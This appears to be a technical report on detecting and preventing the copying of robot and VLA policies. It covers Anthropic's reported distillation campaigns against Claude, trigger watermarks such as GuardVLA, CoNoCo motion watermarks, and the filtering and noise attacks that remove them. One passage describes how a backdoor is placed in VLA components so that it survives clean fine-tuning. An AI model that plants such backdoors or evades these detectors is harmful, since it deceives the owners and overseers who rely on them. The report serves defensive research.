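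The experiments described above copied research policies in simulation. The large commercial campaigns that Anthropic has reported targeted its language model, Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of training their models on Claude's outputs. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax.

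Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the matter, and Fortune (2026) reported its statement as an allegation. The statement is still useful for understanding how a provider might detect such a campaign.

According to Anthropic, the companies bought access from resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced banned ones. One reseller's network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gave the student model more to learn from than the answer alone.

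Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of 667 per account. A robot making five queries a second would reach that average in a little over two minutes. Running continuously, it would pass DeepSeek's reported total within nine hours and reach 16 million in 37 days.

Thirty-seven days of robot data wouldn't necessarily make an equally good copy. One exchange with Claude can contain a long piece of reasoning or a whole computer program, while successive images from a robot are often almost identical. But a company that sells access to a robot policy has to expect enormous numbers of queries from honest customers, so high volume is much weaker evidence of copying than it is for a language model.

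### Rate limits and suspicious queries

A rate limit has to leave an honest customer's robot enough queries to work. If the robot needs five a second, the limit must allow 432,000 a day. One account would then need about 14 months to make 180 million queries, which would deter some copiers, but 100 accounts could make them in about four days.

Fake accounts should be harder to get for a robot policy than for a chatbot. The provider probably has fewer customers, and could ask each one to show that it owns a robot and set the limit based on how many robots it has registered. But a real robotics company would pass these checks, and it is also the kind of customer most likely to want a copy of the policy.

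Providers can look for unusual patterns as well as high volumes of requests. Anthropic uses automated classifiers and looks for accounts that act together, for example by sending similar requests at coordinated times. It says the campaigns stood out because they sent huge numbers of repetitive prompts about a few valuable abilities. But requests from legitimate robots can also be repetitive, since a robot that packs boxes may send similar images all day.

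Chen and colleagues point out that their attack uses only normal situations, so its queries look like ordinary use. They suggest imitation learning might still leave a recognisable pattern, but they did not develop a detector.

A robot provider could check whether each query is physically consistent with the previous answer. If the policy tells the arm to move two centimetres to the left, the next joint readings should show roughly that movement. Queries from old recordings would fail this test. So would queries made using DAgger, because the student controls the robot, so the arm doesn't follow the teacher's commands.

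The check would produce false alarms, because an honest customer might stop the arm by hand, smooth the commands, or test the policy on recordings before trusting it with a machine. A copier could also pass the check by letting the teacher policy control a real robot and cloning the results. Copying this way would be slower, and the copier would lose the advantage of choosing the situations, but they could still disturb the robot to collect varied data.

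### Returning less, and altering the actions

A provider can withhold anything that the robot doesn't need, such as the velocities, the latent seed and the text explanations. This does little harm unless customers use them. Ning and colleagues' steering method, for example, would no longer work, so honest customers would lose a way to adapt the policy. The driving company that needs explanations to investigate an accident would lose those too.

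The provider could also return fewer actions at a time. A robot that carries out ten actions from each chunk of 50 doesn't normally need the other 40, but they let it keep moving for a short time instead of stopping if the next response arrives late.

Any API for a policy has to return the policy's action. Defences for image classifiers often hide the model's confidence and return only its final answer, but this would not stop Chen and colleagues' attack, which needs only the action.

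Altering a policy's actions could make them less useful for training a copy. Behzadan and Hsu propose that the policy choose randomly among actions whose estimated value is close to the best action's. If the best action is worth 10 and the permitted loss is 0.2, the policy could choose any action worth at least 9.8. They did not test the idea. Small losses can also add up, and a loss of up to 0.2 at each of 500 steps could total as much as 100.

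A copier can remove some of the random noise a provider adds to its answers by repeating a query and averaging the results. If the provider adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees to a steering angle, the average of 100 answers has an error of about 0.01 degrees. To prevent this, the provider could calculate the noise from the image and a secret key, so that the same image always gets the same answer. The copier could then average the answers for slightly different images instead.

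Random changes might even help the copier, because they push the robot into more varied situations, where its next actions show how the policy recovers. Simchowitz and colleagues' results suggest that such data makes cloning more reliable, provided the copier can filter out enough of the noise.

The main objection to altering a policy's actions is that those actions move a machine. A language model can often replace a word with a synonym harmlessly, but a car whose heading is off by half a degree will be 26 centimetres from its intended path after 30 metres, unless it corrects itself. An arm inserting a plug may fail if it is a few millimetres out. The provider would have to repeat its safety tests with the alterations switched on, and a customer whose robot caused an injury could reasonably ask whether the alterations contributed.

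Altering the actions only for suspicious accounts would spare most customers, but each false alarm would send deliberately worse commands to an honest customer's robots. It would be safer to bring a suspicious account's robots to a controlled stop and then suspend the account.

Publishers of robot data have a safer option, because no robot moves in response to a published recording. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) describes a method that alters the camera images in robot demonstrations but not the recorded actions. The changes mislead a network that trains on the images, but are designed to have little effect on the predictions of existing policies. An API provider can't do this because the customer supplies the images, so the provider can alter only the actions it returns.

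## Watermarks activated by a secret trigger

An owner can watermark a policy by training it to respond in a distinctive way to a secret input, called a trigger. To test a suspect model, the owner gives it the trigger and checks for that response, which an independently developed model should not produce. Attackers use the same technique to plant hidden misbehaviour in networks, so researchers call it a backdoor.

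### From image classifiers to policies

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, used triggers to watermark networks that recognise objects in images. They chose 100 abstract images, gave each a random label such as "automobile", and included them in the training data. The marked networks returned the assigned label for all 100 images. An unmarked network with ten possible labels did so for seven images, and one with 100 possible labels did so for one, about what random guessing would produce. Watermarking barely changed accuracy on ordinary images.

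This method lets an owner calculate the chance of a false accusation. With ten possible labels, an unmarked network has a one-in-ten chance of matching each image, however it was designed or trained, because the labels are random. Its chance of matching 30 or more out of 100 is less than one in a million. The calculation is valid only if the owner chose the labels before seeing the suspect model. Adi and colleagues therefore have the owner publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the images and labels without revealing them. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) points out that a dishonest owner could still pick images that many networks misclassify in the same way.

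Triggers are riskier in a policy than in an image classifier, because each action changes what the sensors record next and so affects every later action. If a trigger made a driving policy swerve, the car might be in another lane before the next image arrived. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021) warn in *Temporal Watermarks for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* that a single abnormal state can make a machine crash. Many policies also choose their actions partly at random, so one unusual action is weak evidence of a watermark.

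### A secret environment

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, avoided this danger by putting the trigger in situations that never occur in normal use. They used CartPole, a pole-balancing task whose simulator limits the cart's position to between −4.8 and 4.8 and the pole's angle to between −24 and 24 degrees. They created a second environment with four states just outside these limits, at positions of −5 or 5 and angles of −25 or 25 degrees.

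In each of the four states, one action earns a point and leads to the next state, while the other loses a point and ends the run. The correct sequence is right, left, right, left, repeated. During training, the policy did one run in the secret environment after every ten runs of the normal task.

The marked policy scored 500, the maximum, in both CartPole and the secret environment. Three unmarked policies also scored 500 on CartPole but averaged 1.4 to 2.8 in the secret environment.

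A score of 500 is weaker evidence of a watermark than it appears. A policy that always takes the same action in the same state makes only four separate choices, however many times it goes round the four-state loop. If an unmarked policy's choices were like coin tosses, it would have a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right and scoring 500. With 40 states instead of four, the chance would fall to about one in a trillion. Behzadan and Hsu note that more complex sequences also take more resources to train.

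The test requires the suspect policy to accept sensor readings that its normal environment cannot produce. Chen and colleagues object that a copier could easily recognise such readings and falsify the policy's responses. Checking for pole angles above 24 degrees would be enough. Behzadan and Hsu did not test whether fine-tuning removes the watermark. A copy trained by imitation may lack it, since the copies in the 2020 extraction study by Chen and colleagues behaved quite differently from the marked originals in a secret environment.

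### Unusual actions in safe states

The 2021 method uses ordinary states in which the choice of action makes little difference. To find them, a program runs the unmarked policy in a simulator and looks for states where the policy doesn't strongly favor one action. In each of these states, the program tries every action except the policy's top choice and continues to the end of the run. If the policy still reaches a minimum score every time, the state is safe to use. For a car, such a state might be a wide, empty road where it could keep slightly to the left or right.

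The owner then retrains the policy with an extra reward for choosing a different action in these states. In CartPole, Chen and colleagues changed the preferred action in only every second state, because changing it in every state made the system too fragile. They then recorded how often the retrained policy chose each action along a sequence of six states and used these proportions as the watermark.

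To test a suspect policy, the auditor puts it in the first state of the sequence, records 10,000 actions and calculates how often it chose each one. The auditor does the same for the later states. If the policy cannot reach the next state in the sequence, the test treats it as unmarked. Otherwise, the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far its behaviour in each state differs from the watermark:

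d = Σ p log(p/p′)

Here p is the probability of an action in the watermark, p′ is its probability in the suspect policy, and the sum covers all possible actions. The auditor adds up d over the states in each sequence and averages the totals. If the average is 0.5 or less, the auditor classifies the suspect as a copy.

Suppose the marked policy pushes the cart left 30% of the time in a certain state. With natural logarithms, a suspect policy that pushes left 35% of the time adds only 0.006 to the total. One that pushes left 70% of the time adds 0.34, so two such states would clear it.

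Chen and colleagues tested the method on CartPole and on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. They used 20 marked policies for each task, plus 120 unmarked policies for CartPole and 80 for LunarLander. They either included the watermark from the start of training or added it to a finished policy.

| Result | CartPole, marked from the start | CartPole, marked later | LunarLander, marked from the start | LunarLander, marked later |
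|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked policies detected | 96.7% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Unmarked policies wrongly flagged | 4.2% | 5.8% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Detected after fine-tuning | 95% | 83% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Detected after compression to 16-bit numbers | 91.5% | 89.2% | 98.3% | 95.8% |

The marked policies still reached the passing score for their tasks on average. The fine-tuning was fairly light, at 50 runs for CartPole and 100 for LunarLander, or about 10% of LunarLander's full training.

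The false-positive rates are too high to support an accusation of theft. Safe states would also be harder to find for a real robot. CartPole has two possible actions and LunarLander has four, so a program can try them all. A robot arm's movements are continuous, so the program could try only a sample and might miss a dangerous one. The test also needs thousands of actions from the same state, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but not in traffic.

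### How GuardVLA marks a policy

GuardVLA (Sun et al., May 2026) brings trigger watermarks to large robot policies. It is mainly for an owner who releases a VLA and later suspects someone of using it without permission.

Sun and colleagues first tried to recognise a copy by its ordinary behaviour, but different VLAs performed the same task too similarly. The marked policy had a similarity score of 1.000, and unmarked ones scored about 0.998. GuardVLA therefore uses a separate verification mode, in which the auditor temporarily replaces parts of the suspect network. *LoRo-Mark* (2026) similarly keeps a software agent's ownership checks in a branch that only an authenticated request can activate.

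In a VLA, a vision network extracts features from the camera images, and a component called the projector converts them into a form the language model can use. The language model combines them with the written instruction, and an action head turns the result into movements. GuardVLA marks and tests the policy in four steps.

The owner chooses a secret message of six binary digits, 010101 in the experiments. A separate network makes small changes to each training image to encode the message. The owner then fine-tunes the policy on the altered images without changing the recorded actions, so the policy learns to do its normal job while the altered images leave a trace in its weights. For π0.5, Sun and colleagues instead warped the images slightly in a secret pattern.

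The method also trains two comparison models. The clean model learns from the original images, while the noise model learns from images containing random messages other than the secret one. Without the noise model, a detector might respond to any hidden message, including another owner's. Fine-tuning each comparison model took about 228 GPU-hours, roughly the same as fine-tuning the protected policy, so the method triples the GPU time for this stage.

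**Training the detector.** The detector consists of a new projector, called the trigger projector, and a classifier head that outputs the probability that the watermark is present. The triplet loss teaches the trigger projector to separate the marked policy from the other two:

L = max(0, d(c, r) − d(c, w) + 0.5)

Here c, r and w are the trigger projector's outputs for the clean, noise and watermarked models, and d is the distance between two outputs after scaling both to length 1. If r is 0.2 from c and w is 0.4 from c, the loss is 0.3. The loss is zero when w is at least 0.5 farther from c than r is.

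A classification loss trains both parts of the detector to give the watermarked model a high probability p(w) and the other two low ones:

L = −log p(w) − log(1 − p(c)) − log(1 − p(r))

A number called λ sets the balance between the two losses. Training the detector took only 14 minutes on one graphics processor.

To test a suspect policy, the auditor first checks that it can still perform its tasks, then replaces its projector with the trigger projector and its action head with the classifier head. The images the auditor uses contain no hidden message. The replacement projector is the trigger that reveals the watermark, so someone using the policy normally cannot activate it by accident.

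The auditor runs 50 trials of each task, records ten probabilities per trial and averages them all. Sun and colleagues call this average the watermark identification confidence. It is only the classifier's average output, so a confidence of 99% does not mean that an accusation has a 99% chance of being right.

### Performance and persistence

Sun and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT, the smaller VLA-Adapter and π0.5 on four groups of simulated tasks from LIBERO. The table gives average success over the four groups. Their unmarked policies were officially released models, so small differences in success may come from separate training runs rather than the watermark.

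| Policy | Success without watermark | Success with watermark | Confidence on marked policies | Highest confidence on unmarked or noise models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.2% | 96.1% | 99.72–100% | 0.60% |
| VLA-Adapter | 95.2% | 96.0% | 99.85–100% | 0.50% |
| π0.5 | 95.9% | 96.9% | 99.85% | 0.03% |

The watermark did little harm on average. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 99.6% to 96.8% on tasks about spatial positions, while VLA-Adapter's rose from 89.8% to 93.4% on the longest tasks. The separation between marked and unmarked models was very clear for all three policies.

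Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned watermarked policies on unaltered images, as someone who had copied a policy might. They adapted a policy watermarked on the long tasks to the spatial tasks, where its success rate rose to almost 99%. In another test, they kept the long tasks but removed one of the two camera views, and the success rate settled at 85–87%. The detector's confidence stayed close to 100% throughout both tests.

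Not all triggers survive fine-tuning this well. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026), a study of malicious backdoors in VLAs, found that an earlier kind of backdoor worked only 31.7% of the time on LIBERO after fine-tuning on clean data. The study's own method, which puts the backdoor in parts of the network that fine-tuning hardly changes, worked 95.3% of the time.

Sun and colleagues also prove that GuardVLA's watermark remains detectable if fine-tuning moves the weights by less than Δ/(2L). Δ is the gap between the detector's scores for marked and unmarked models, and L is the most that a score can change per unit of movement in the weights. An owner can't use the proof to determine how much fine-tuning a particular policy can withstand unless someone measures L for that policy. The experiments are more informative, but they covered only one simulated arm and related tasks. A copier who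 adapted the policy to a different robot might change the weights much more.

Compression did not remove the watermark either. 4-bit quantisation, which limits each stored weight to 16 possible values, cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 96.8% to 86.4%, but the detector's confidence stayed at 100%. Sun and colleagues also tested a form of distillation, which a later section covers.

They then simulated an attacker who had the detector and trained the policy to fool it. Success fell to 86.6%, and the confidence again stayed at 100%. But the training gave fooling the detector only one hundredth of the weight it gave performing the task well. An attacker who gave it more weight might remove the watermark, though the policy's performance might fall further. The result is therefore weak evidence that the watermark could survive once an attacker has seen the detector, for example in a court case.

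### Getting inside the suspect model

GuardVLA needs more than black-box access to the suspect model. Its trigger projector must receive features from the model's vision network and pass its output to the language model, and its classifier needs the language model's output. Sun and colleagues assume an authorised audit, in which the accused company provides interfaces to these components without revealing all its weights or its training data.

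A hostile company can refuse to cooperate, and the owner would then need a court order. A dishonest company might connect the interfaces to a public model instead of the one it sells. The auditor could partly guard against this by running the model with its original components and checking that its actions match those of the company's robots. The detector also requires a network with compatible connections, so it may not work if the copier replaced the language model with one of a different size.

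A court that can order access to these components could probably also let an independent expert inspect the weights. If the copier had changed the policy only slightly, comparing the two sets of weights would be simpler than using GuardVLA. The watermark would be more useful if both companies had started from the same public model, since their weights could then be similar even without copying. In the OpenVLA-OFT tests, GuardVLA could distinguish the protected policy from a clean comparison model, although both came from the public OpenVLA.

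Sun and colleagues also tried replacing the action head with one that makes a marked policy move the robot arm along a distinctive path. A judge might find such a path easier to understand than a probability. The test still requires access to the suspect's components. Sun and colleagues show the paths but don't report how often the test is wrong.

An owner who wants to use trigger watermarks to find out which customer leaked a policy also needs a separate trigger for each customer, as Liu and colleagues point out. With GuardVLA, the owner would presumably have to fine-tune a separate version of the policy for each customer, at about 227 GPU-hours per version in Sun and colleagues' setup. Ten customers would take about 2,270 GPU-hours, not counting any further comparison models. A six-digit binary message also allows only 64 variants, though an owner could use a longer message.

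### Could GuardVLA accuse an innocent developer?

A detector can mistake an unmarked policy for a marked one. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues trained a version with the classifier head but no trigger projector. It gave 99.9% confidence to the marked policy and 0.02% to the noise model, but it also gave 98% to an officially released model that had no watermark. The classifier had overfitted, learning to tell its training models apart by something other than the watermark.

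Adding the trigger projector reduced the official model's score to 0.01%, which solved the problem for that model. But the experiment shows that a detector can perform almost perfectly on one comparison model and still flag an innocent developer's model as stolen.

The full detector can also make such mistakes if its settings are wrong. For VLA-Adapter, λ values below 7 raised the scores of clean models, and values above 9 raised the scores of noise models. Sun and colleagues chose 8. An owner has to choose λ for each new policy by checking the scores of models known to be innocent. Those models can't then serve as an independent test, because the owner has tuned the detector to them.

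Sun and colleagues set the accusation threshold from the scores of the clean and noise models, and give an upper limit on the rate of false claims. With 5,000 scores from each model, this limit would be about 1.4 percentage points above the chosen rate, at 95% confidence. But the calculation treats the scores as independent samples from innocent models in general, when they all come from the same two models. More trials on those two models would lower the calculated limit without showing how the detector responds to another developer's policy.

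The number of innocent models matters more than the number of trials. The main tests appear to include nine official models: four versions of OpenVLA-OFT and four of VLA-Adapter, one for each group of tasks, and a single π0.5. Even if all nine were new to the detector and it flagged none of them, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 28% at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, an auditor would need to test about 300 innocent models without a false alarm. Training that many would take about 68,000 GPU-hours, but the auditor could use publicly available fine-tuned models instead.

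These models should include those most likely to cause a false alarm, such as policies that other companies fine-tuned from the same public model on the same public recordings. *Holmes* (2025) notes that another kind of ownership test can mistake an independent model for a copy when both were trained on similar data. Image processing could also cause false alarms, since a company that compresses all its camera images might leave a consistent pattern that resembles a hidden message. *DeepTracer* (2025) tested a watermark for image classifiers on unmarked models trained on altered and combined images. These scored between 0.04% and 4.5%, well below the 20% needed for an accusation. GuardVLA needs a similar test with robot policies.

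Another safeguard is to try a false trigger on the suspect model itself. Meng, Gong and colleagues did this in *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) for language-model agents that solve problems by running code or searching the web. They put a secret phrase in the prompts of 5% of the training examples and added a harmless extra action to those examples, such as checking the version of a software library. An agent trained on this data performs the extra action more often when it sees the phrase. The average AUC was 0.94 for a model with seven billion parameters.

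To check for a coincidence, Meng and colleagues compare the agent's response to the secret phrase with its response to an irrelevant one, "OK!". An innocent agent that often checks library versions should do so about equally often with either phrase. The suspect model serves as its own control, so the auditor has less need for a representative set of innocent models.

An auditor could adapt this idea to GuardVLA by training additional detectors for other secret messages and applying them to the suspect policy. If several of them also gave high confidence scores, the real detector's result would be poor evidence of copying. Each additional detector would need its own marked policy to learn from, which would take about 227 GPU-hours, so an owner could train only a few.

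## Watermarks that can be read from a robot's movements

GuardVLA works only if the auditor can reach components inside the suspect policy, and a hostile company can refuse access. The auditor might still be able to film the company's robots without its cooperation. Colored Noise Coherency (CoNoCo), which Amir and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is a watermark for auditors who have only a recording of a robot's movements. The owner uses a secret key to shape the small random variations in a policy's actions, and an auditor with the same key looks for those variations in the recording. Amir and colleagues also suggest using it after a crash, when investigators could identify the policy from traffic-camera footage even if someone had altered the car's logs.

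### Between the command and the camera

An auditor who has only video faces the same obstacles as a copier who films a robot: unsynchronised clocks, commands altered by physics, and noisy measurements. The recording may also start long after the policy did. If the auditor assumes that a policy outputs 20 actions per second but the true rate is 20.2, the reconstructed watermark will be off by half a second after 50 seconds. If the watermark rises and falls about once per second, its reconstructed peaks will then line up with the recorded troughs.

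Physics can also hide a command almost completely. A wheeled robot that receives rapidly alternating commands to go left and right barely moves, and it moves slightly late. The auditor usually doesn't know exactly how much the movement is reduced or delayed. The watermark is also small compared with the movements the robot makes to do its job.

### Replacing the policy's noise

CoNoCo is designed for Gaussian policies, which add random noise, ε, directly to a mean action. Normally, each value of ε is independent of the previous ones. Engineers call this white noise, because it has equal power at all frequencies. CoNoCo replaces it with coloured noise, W, whose power lies mostly in one frequency band. The key consists of the limits of this band and a seed, a number from which a random-number generator always produces the same sequence. (This is not the latent seed of a generative policy.)

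The owner's software generates white noise from the seed and passes it through a band-pass filter, which removes most of the power outside the band. The software then rescales the result to a variance of 1 and uses it instead of ε. Each dimension of the action, such as forward speed or the torque on one joint, gets its own sequence.

The filter has to allow for uncertainty about how many actions the policy takes per second. If the secret band is 1–2 Hz and the rate might be anywhere from 18 to 22, the filter keeps frequencies from 1/22 to 2/18 of a cycle per action. At 20 actions per second, that is 0.9 to 2.2 Hz, which covers the whole band.

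Replacing the noise doesn't change the probability distribution of any single action. Each filtered value is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian values, so it is also Gaussian. A very simple filter shows this:

W(k) = [X(k) + X(k−1)] / √2

If X takes the values 0.8, 0.4 and −1.2, W takes the values 0.85 and −0.57. W has a variance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1, the same as X.

Neighbouring values of W share one of their inputs, however, so their correlation is 0.5. A long series of actions can therefore affect the robot differently even though each action looks normal. This happened in a simulated task where a cart balances a pendulum. A band of 1.2–2.49 Hz interfered with the policy's performance until Amir and colleagues lowered it to 0.1–1.5 Hz.

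### Spectral coherency

To test a recording, the auditor measures the robot's velocity in each frame. A program then regenerates the secret noise and stretches or compresses it to match each of many possible policy rates. For each rate, the program calculates the spectral coherency between the noise and the measured velocity, which is how consistently the two signals are related at a given frequency.

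The program cuts both signals into short segments. In each segment, it finds the strength of the two signals at frequency f and the difference in their timing, or phase. If one always lags the other by the same amount, the segments reinforce each other when the program averages them. If the lag varies randomly, they mostly cancel out. The formula is

C(f) = S_XY(f) / √(S_XX(f) S_YY(f))

X is the secret noise and Y is the recorded movement. S_XX and S_YY are their powers at frequency f, and S_XY is the average that preserves the phase difference between them. The magnitude of C is 0 if the signals are unrelated and 1 if one follows the other perfectly. The program averages this magnitude over the secret band and the dimensions of movement for each possible policy rate, then uses the highest average as the score.

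Coherency is useful because it can ignore much of the robot's physics. A linear system responds to the sum of two commands with the sum of its responses to each, and a time-invariant system responds in the same way whenever it receives a command. If a system is both, it can change the strength and phase of each frequency, but by the same factor H(f) throughout the recording. This gives S_YY = |H|²S_XX and |S_XY| = |H|S_XX, so

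|C| = |H|S_XX / √(S_XX × |H|²S_XX) = 1

Suppose a robot responds to a 1 Hz command at 30% of its strength and a tenth of a second late. The top and bottom of the fraction both fall to 0.3 S_XX, and the constant delay doesn't affect the magnitude, so the result is unchanged. An auditor can therefore look for a watermark in the robot's velocity even if the owner put it into the motor torques.

Real robots only approximate this. For example, a limb behaves differently when it touches the ground, and if the phase changes from one segment to the next, the signal partly cancels in the average. The policy's noise can also change in size when the policy switches from cautious to decisive movement, which spreads some of the watermark's power outside the secret band. Averaging over several joints helps if some of them behave more regularly than others.

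### How strong the watermark must be

With other movement and measurement errors in the recording, the coherency falls below 1. It depends on the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR), which is the power of the watermark in the recording divided by the power of everything else at that frequency. If the watermark is independent of everything else, the squared coherency is simply its share of the total power:

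|C|² = SINR / (SINR + 1)

With a ratio of 1, the watermark supplies half the power, so |C|² is 0.5 and |C| is 0.71. With a ratio of 0.1, |C|² is 0.1/1.1 = 0.091 and |C| is 0.30.

A coherency of 0.30 stands out only if the recording is long enough, because unrelated signals also have some coherency by chance. With one segment, |C| is always 1 because there is nothing to cancel. Unrelated signals have an average |C| of about 0.41 with five independent segments and about 0.10 with 78. Amir and colleagues recommend segments of 64 samples for a recording of 5,000, which gives 78 segments without overlap. A watermark with a ratio of 0.1 would stand out in that recording but not in one with five segments.

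Friction and inertia weaken the watermark and the policy's other movements by the same factor at each frequency, but they don't affect the camera's errors. If friction and inertia make the watermark too small for the camera to measure, coherency can't recover it.

### Tests on a robot and in simulation

The real-world test used RoboMaster, a small wheeled robot, driving to random points on a floor. Amir and colleagues recorded 40 runs with the watermark and 40 without, each lasting 50 seconds, or about 1,000 actions. They measured the robot's movements with a motion-capture system, which locates the robot using several cameras. CoNoCo was consistently among the best of the four methods at telling watermarked runs from unwatermarked ones, and the watermark had no visible effect on the robot's routes.

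The tests with ordinary video took place in simulation. The policies controlled forces on a moving vehicle, balanced a pendulum, or moved the joints of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. A program estimated the velocities from rendered top-down or side-view images alone. With 100 runs per task, detection was nearly perfect on the robot's sensor data and high on video. It remained strong in another simulated task where obstacles limited how much the policy could vary its movements.

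No earlier watermark was designed for remote detection, so Amir and colleagues adapted three methods for comparison.

| Method | Signal in the actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-sine | A sum of waves at secret frequencies | Detected well, but also with the wrong key |
| Correlation | A secret random sequence, matched directly in time | Poor detection |
| Tournament | A secret scoring rule selects among several random actions, adapted from Google's text watermark SynthID | Poor detection |
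| CoNoCo | Random noise in a secret band | Detected well, and only with the right key |

The multi-sine method probably fails with wrong keys because it measures power at the frequencies a key selects, and different keys can select similar ones. CoNoCo also checks that the movement follows one particular random sequence. The comparison may favour CoNoCo somewhat, since its inventors adapted and tuned the competing methods.

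A court would need a much lower false-positive rate than these experiments can establish. Even if none of the 40 unmarked RoboMaster runs had caused a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 7% at the 95% confidence level. Because the signal is keyed, the auditor can get better evidence by testing the same recording against thousands of random keys that share the secret band and counting how often their scores exceed the real key's. Unlike a proper test of GuardVLA, this needs no additional trained models. As with trigger images, the owner has to commit to the key beforehand, in this case before anyone makes the recording.

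In *Robot Motion as a Keyed Communication Channel* (2026), Chang, Amir and colleagues used CoNoCo to send short messages and tried to decode them with the wrong keys. The messages were made up of symbols, and each possible symbol had its own secret noise sequence. With the wrong keys, the decoder identified 24.8% of the symbols sent by RoboMaster robots, where guessing would give 25%. In a simulated football game with 64 possible symbols, it identified 1.5%, also about what guessing would give.

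### Recording conditions

Detection stopped improving after about 1,000 time steps in most of the environments Amir and colleagues tested. That took 50 seconds in the navigation tasks, where the policy made 20 decisions per second, and 25 seconds for the faster pendulum policy. An auditor who films a robot for several minutes should have plenty of data, if the watermark stays the same and the robot stays in view.

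The basic detector fails if the recording starts well after the watermark, so Amir and colleagues added a step that finds the offset. It compares the phases of the regenerated noise and the movement, ignoring their relative strengths, then shifts the noise to where the two match best. With this step, the AUC stayed close to 1.0 even for large offsets.

Detection still worked when 200 frames were missing at random (20% of the frames in the navigation and pendulum tasks and 5% in HalfCheetah). It also tolerated much more variation in the time between frames than the researchers measured on the real robot.

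To test the effect of camera angle, they took the RoboMaster's motion-capture data and calculated how its movements would appear on a tilted plane. Detection got worse only when the tilt exceeded 60 degrees in both directions. This makes sense because a tilt mostly shrinks the apparent movement by a constant factor, which coherency ignores. A real camera at such an angle would also measure the robot's position less accurately, which the calculation leaves out.

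Obstructions are a harder problem. In every video test, the camera was stationary and had a full view of the robot. In a warehouse, shelves and passing workers would hide it for seconds at a time, and a robot arm often blocks the view of its own joints. Amir and colleagues leave this problem to future work on computer vision.

### Removing the watermark with noise

CoNoCo's watermark is in the noise, not in the policy's weights, so someone who has the weights can avoid it by running the policy with an ordinary random-number generator or by using the mean action without noise. CoNoCo is therefore useful mainly when the owner still controls the software that draws the noise, as in a hosted API or a sealed package. Even then, a customer can change the actions before they reach the robot.

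The simplest change is to add more noise, which lowers the SINR. On the simulated pendulum, even a modest amount made detection much worse, but it also ruined the balancing. HalfCheetah tolerated more noise, and its watermark remained detectable when the added noise was stronger than the policy's own actions. Amir and colleagues conclude that a copier would have to destroy the policy's value to escape detection.

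Chang and colleagues later found a task where noise can hide the watermark with little harm to performance. In Discovery, a simulated vehicle drives to a target while sending one of eight possible messages over 12 seconds. Noise five times as strong as the watermark reduced correct decoding from 100% to 16.5%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing, but increased the vehicle's average distance from its target by only 0.5%. The vehicle moves slowly enough for the random pushes to average out. In a spacecraft-landing task, by contrast, noise slightly weaker than the watermark left every message readable but reduced the share of successful landings from 79.2% to 6.8%.

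Adding noise would therefore be more useful to someone who copied a policy for a cleaning robot than for one that has to insert a plug. Even on the cleaning robot, the noise would make the commands jerky and could wear out the motors sooner, though Chang and colleagues did not measure wear or energy use.

### The dispute over filtering

A copier who finds the secret band can remove it with a band-stop filter, which suppresses one range of frequencies and leaves the others largely unchanged. Amir and colleagues argue that this also harms the policy, because the filter removes any useful movements in the band. They tested this on an artificial signal that stood in for a policy's behaviour and had 60% of its content in the secret band. A strong filter raised the signal's distortion to 37.5%.

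Their own tuning advice weakens this argument. They recommend a band that the policy uses as little as possible, because the watermark is then easier to detect and less likely to disturb the robot. By their rough rule, removing a band that contains 5% of a policy's movement distorts the movement by only about 5%. An owner could choose a band that the policy uses more, so that filtering it out would cause more distortion. But if the policy's movements in that band had ten times the watermark's power, the SINR would be at most 0.1, and the auditor would need a longer recording.

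Liu and colleagues tested how filtering affects a watermark in the actions of robot-arm policies. They added a secret combination of sine waves at 1–2 Hz to recorded actions from 100 runs of π0.5 and 200 of LingBot-VA, a world-action model. They then applied a filter that suppressed frequencies of 0.8–2.2 Hz. The table shows the share of marked runs they detected when testing each run on its own, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

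| Policy | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 82% | 17% |
| LingBot-VA | 95% | 18% |

When Liu and colleagues moved the filter to other frequencies, the detection score stayed high, so the drop came from filtering the watermark's frequency band and not from filtering in general. The filter changed each action value by about 0.06 on average (root mean square). They consider this harmless because other changes to the actions had to be much larger before the robot failed its tasks, but they report no success rates for robots running with the filter. The filter also delays some movements, which could matter when the arm makes contact with an object.

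This was not a test of CoNoCo. Sine waves produce sharp peaks in the spectrum that a copier can easily find, whereas CoNoCo's noise produces a broader rise that could pass for ordinary movement. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated copier might still find the band by averaging over a long period. According to Chang and colleagues, the copier would need a reference for how the robot moves without the watermark, unless the owner reused the same noise sequences. Once the copier knows the band, the filter should work much the same way on either kind of signal.

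Chang and colleagues, who include all three inventors of CoNoCo, then filtered CoNoCo's noise in Discovery. They assumed that the copier knew the band, and chose one that overlapped the policy's main frequencies, which should make filtering unusually harmful to the policy's performance. A higher-order filter cuts the band more sharply and deeply.

| Attack | Messages decoded correctly | Change in commands | Increase in distance from target |
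|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise, 1.67 times the watermark | 67.0% | 36.2% | 0.1% |
| Noise, 5 times the watermark | 16.5% | 108.5% | 0.5% |
| Filter of order 2 | 22.5% | 36.2% | 4.3% |
| Filter of order 6 | 12.3% | 53.6% | 12.2% |
| Filter of order 10 | 12.0% | 66.5% | 21.5% |

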